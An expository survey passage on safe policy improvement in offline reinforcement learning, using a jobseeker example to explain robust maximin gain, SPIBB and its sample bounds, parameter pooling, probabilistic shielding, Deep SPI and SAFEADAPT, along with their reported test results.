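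Suppose a jobseeker is either in work or out of work each month. Without help, someone out of work has a 20 per cent chance of being in work next month, and someone in work has a 90 per cent chance of staying there. A month in work earns a reward of 1, and a month out of work earns 0. Each month counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, so the discount factor γ is 0.95 and permanent work is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If the agency never helps, the values of the two states satisfy

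V(in) = 1 + 0.95 × [ 0.90 V(in) + 0.10 V(out) ]

V(out) = 0.95 × [ 0.20 V(in) + 0.80 V(out) ]

which gives about 14.3 for someone in work and 11.3 for someone out of work.

Suppose the agency estimates the chance of finding work at 22 per cent instead of the true 20. The estimated value of being out of work rises from 11.3 to 11.8, because the wrong probability applies every month the person is out of work. If the error affected only the first month, the rise would be 0.95 × 0.02 × 3.0, or about 0.06, which is about an eighth as much. Petrik and colleagues derive the general rule, which weights each state's one-step error by the discounted number of visits to that state. In the worst case, the total error grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 400 at γ = 0.95 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

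### Judging both policies by the same model

As with single decisions, the aim of safe policy improvement is a policy π such that

Pr( V(π) ≥ V(π₀) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ζ is the permitted loss, δ is the permitted error rate and V is the value from the starting state. The sample-splitting method from 2015 aims at the same guarantee, but it weights the records, and over a sequence the weights multiply. If the new policy takes the recorded action twice as often as the old one in each of 20 months, the record's weight is 2²⁰, more than a million.

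In 2016, Petrik and colleagues instead used the records to build a set of plausible transition models. They proposed choosing the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the baseline across that set, which applies maximin gain to sequences of decisions. They argued mainly against the standard test, which accepted a new policy only if its value in its worst model was higher than the baseline's value in the baseline's best model.

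In one example, a new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in a first state, where the transitions are known. Both policies then reach a second state that is worth either −10 or +10. The new policy's total is −9 or 11, and the baseline's is −10 or 10. The standard test compares the new policy's worst total, −9, with the baseline's best, 10, and rejects the new policy even though it is better by 1 in either case. Comparing both policies under the same model cancels the shared uncertainty and gives a worst-case gain of 1.

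Choosing at random between actions can also raise the worst-case gain. In another of their examples, one action gains 1 under the first plausible model and 0 under the second, and another action does the reverse. Each action alone has a worst-case gain of 0, but choosing between them by coin toss gains 0.5 on average under either model.

The exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Petrik and colleagues proposed a shortcut that treats the transitions under the baseline's actions as known exactly. They tested it on a simulated website and on a battery that buys and sells electricity. With few samples, optimising the estimated model could do much worse than the baseline, while the shortcut still improved on it. The battery problem was easier to learn because the physics was known, which left only the movements between ten price levels uncertain,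 rather than the results of all 1,000 combinations of state and action.

### Copying the old rule where data are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, criticised this shortcut. If the baseline sometimes takes every action, the shortcut treats every transition as known and becomes ordinary optimisation. Their own method, SPIBB, is simpler:

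1. Count how often each pair of state and action appears in the records.
2. For every pair with a count below a threshold N∧, copy the baseline's probability of taking that action.
3. In each state, give the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action has the highest estimated long-run value.
4. Recalculate the values under the new policy and repeat step 3 until nothing changes.

Suppose the agency can offer people out of work coaching or a course, and people in work follow-up calls. Its caseworkers have chosen actions partly at random, and the threshold is 20. The last three columns show how often each policy takes each action.

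| State and action | Records | In work next month | Baseline | Ordinary optimisation | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of work: no help | 65 | 20% | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| Out of work: coaching | 30 | 30% | 30% | 0% | 95% |
| Out of work: course | 5 | 40% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| In work: no calls | 190 | 90% | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| In work: calls | 10 | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% |

Ordinary optimisation relies on data from the five people who took the course and the ten who received calls. Suppose the true rates are 10 per cent for the course and 88 per cent for calls, and the other estimates are correct. For someone out of work, the baseline is then worth 11.9. The rule chosen by ordinary optimisation has an estimated value of 17.7 but a true value of 7.3, while the rule chosen by SPIBB has a true value of 13.1.

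SPIBB's good result here was partly luck. Once a pair passes the threshold, the method uses that pair's estimate without subtracting anything for sampling error. Coaching beat no help by 10 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is also about 10 points. With the error margins that Petrik and colleagues use, coaching's true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 62 per cent, so maximin gain would keep the baseline everywhere.

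SPIBB cannot improve on a deterministic baseline. Actions that the baseline never takes have a count of zero, so SPIBB keeps their probability at zero and the new policy is the same as the old one.

#### How large the threshold should be

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy loses no more than

ζ = [ 4V_max / (1 − γ) ] × √( (2/N∧) log( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − estimated gain

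where V_max is the largest possible size of a value, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The estimated gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the model fitted to the records.

In the jobseeker example, with δ = 0.05, the permitted loss is about 1,325, although no policy can be worth more than 20. Reducing the square-root term to 1 would take about 35 million records of each action in each state.

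In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) reduced the requirement. The factor 2^|S| arises because an action might lead to any of the |S| states, and the analyst has to estimate all those probabilities at once. Wienhöft and colleagues split each transition into a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as "Did it lead to state 1? If not, to state 2?" Each question has only two answers, so the threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. The algorithm doesn't change, because the chain is used only in the proof.

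The table applies both formulas, leaving out the estimated gain, to a problem with four actions, values of at most 1, ζ = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.95.

| States | Records per pair, original bound | Records per pair, yes-or-no bound |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million |

A further refinement by Wienhöft and colleagues still needs over 10 million records per pair at 100 states, which they call infeasible in practice.

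Researchers therefore choose the threshold by experiment. Laroche and colleagues mostly use values between 5 and 20, and *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) chooses 10 as the best compromise. With 25 states and a threshold of 10, the original theorem allows a loss of almost 180, even though values cannot exceed 1. The theorem gives no protection at such thresholds, so the case for SPIBB depends on its test results.

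#### What the tests found

Laroche and colleagues ran their main test 100,000 times on a grid of 25 squares. An agent has to reach the opposite corner, and it moves in the intended direction 75 per cent of the time. The baseline policy had a value of 0.4, and the best possible policy had a value of 0.6. They reported the average result and the average of the worst 1 per cent of runs.

On average, ordinary optimisation did better than the baseline, but it sometimes failed badly, even with large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the data only once or twice. SPIBB did better than the baseline even in the worst 1 per cent of runs, except when it had a low threshold and only ten recorded journeys. A method that maximised worst-case value had the same weakness as maximin welfare. Its agent stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful,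 and ignored the goal, so it did worse than ordinary optimisation.

On randomly generated problems with 50 states, SPIBB's advantage depended on how good the baseline was. When the baseline was poor, ordinary optimisation was safe and improved faster. When the baseline was close to optimal, every method lost value in its worst runs, and only SPIBB's losses were small enough for Laroche and colleagues to count it as safe.

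"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" also adapts SPIBB to neural networks and tests it on a simulated helicopter with 10,000 to 30,000 recorded transitions. Positions in the air never repeat exactly, so the method counts similar positions as partial matches. Ordinary deep learning produced policies much worse than the baseline. SPIBB improved the average result, and with a count threshold of at least 8 it also improved the worst tenth of runs.

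Later work extended SPIBB to new settings. For example, *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) adapts it to problems where the decision maker cannot fully observe the state.

### Pooling records from similar situations

An analyst sometimes knows that two transitions have the same probability without knowing what it is. For example, a robot may be equally likely to slip on every patch of ice. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool the records for such transitions before comparing the count with the threshold. Pooling can supply data on an action that the old rule never took in a given state. The assumption of equal probabilities then replaces overlap, as a different assumption did in the Colombian loan study.

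They also discard actions that cannot be optimal. An action can be ruled out without any data if its best possible outcome is worse than one the agent can guarantee another way. A more exact version of this test was too slow to be practical. One program took six hours to establish that it could not discard a single action, and another ran out of time after twelve hours.

Engelen and colleagues ran 1,024 repetitions on each of five simulated problems: a grid, a taxi, a resource-gathering task, Pac-Man and a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. With a threshold of 200, pooling cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on the grid and in rock-paper-scissors. Discarding actions had an effect in only two problems, where it reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 100.

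Pooling also made the worst runs worse in some problems, because one bad estimate now affected many decisions. Raising the threshold to 1,000 reduced these losses in rock-paper-scissors. Engelen and colleagues point out that all the observed losses stayed within the guaranteed limit on lost value. But at a threshold of 200, the limit in rock-paper-scissors was 41.36, which is more than the whole range of total scores (−20 to 20). At 1,000 it was 19.09, still almost half the range.

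### Limiting the risk of unsafe states

A policy can have a high value and still sometimes lead to disaster. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield to SPIBB, a filter that removes risky actions before the search for a better policy begins. The user names the unsafe states and the target states, and must know which transitions are possible. The method then works as follows:

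1. Use the records to put a confidence interval around every transition probability.
2. For each action, calculate the worst-case chance of failing to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state, assuming the safest available choices afterwards.
3. Remove every action for which this chance is not below a limit θ, from both the baseline and the set of possible new policies.
4. Run SPIBB on what remains.

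With probability at least 1 − δ, every action that passes the shield meets the limit. But the limit applies to each choice separately and ignores risks already taken, so the total chance that the policy ever enters an unsafe state can exceed it. Suppose an action has a 10 per cent chance of disaster and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, with a perfectly safe route still open. If θ is 20 per cent, the shield allows the action, yet a policy that takes it ten times in a row runs a 65 per cent risk of disaster. SPIBB's guarantee about value still applies, but only relative to the shielded baseline, which may be worse than the original.

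Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 repetitions on each of four problems, ranging from a river with 26 states to a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000. The thresholds for copying the baseline were between 3 and 7 records. Shielding helped most when data were scarce. In Pac-Man, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run. On a simulated frozen lake with little data, the shielded policies avoided the holes in the ice but never reached the goal.

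The formal guarantee is probably weakest in these small samples. With 1,000 possible transitions and a total error rate of 10 per cent, ten records of an action leave a margin of ±0.70 around each estimated transition probability, and 100 records leave ±0.22. If no action in a state meets the limit, the method allows the least risky action and any that come close to it, but the theorem then no longer applies.

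### Updating a neural network safely

Tables of counts are of little use when a neural network chooses actions from camera images or long case files. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) instead limits how much each update can change the policy. An update may multiply each action's probability by any factor from 2 − C to C, where C is between 1 and 2. If C is 1.2, an action's probability of 5 per cent can change to between 4 and 6 per cent in one update, and would take at least 13 updates to reach 50 per cent.

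With finitely many states and exact knowledge of how much better or worse each action is than the current policy, such updates provably never reduce the value and eventually reach the optimum. Further results allow for errors in a learned model of the environment. On a benchmark of 57 Atari games, the practical algorithm matched or exceeded PPO, a standard learning method. But the method collects new data after every update, so an agency would have to try each intermediate policy on real people, whereas SPIBB needs only old records.

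*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) instead guarantees that a network that behaves safely on one task will stay safe on that task while it learns another. A user labels as forbidden every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state. The method then calculates a range for each of the network's parameters, such that no combination of values within those ranges makes the network prefer a forbidden action on the original task. During training on the new task, it moves any parameter that leaves its range back to the edge.

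The check uses a sufficient condition for the most probable action to be safe. Suppose a state has three safe actions and the network gives them more than three-quarters of the total probability. At least one of them then has more than a quarter, and every unsafe action has less than a quarter, so the most probable action is safe. If the labels are complete and the network always takes its most probable action, the guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

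Anisimov and colleagues tested the method with ten training runs on each of two small grids. After unrestricted training on a frozen lake of 16 squares, the network had learned the new layout perfectly, but only 10 per cent of its journeys on the old layout were safe. A common method that penalises changes to important parameters raised this to 60 per cent. With certified limits, every journey on the old layout was safe, and the network learned the new one equally well. On larger lakes of up to 64 squares, the certified network stayed safe on the old layout but did slightly worse on the new one.

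The certificate does not cover the policy's value or its safety on the new task. In the second test, an agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. After certified training, it still avoided every poisoned apple on the original grid, but its average reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91.
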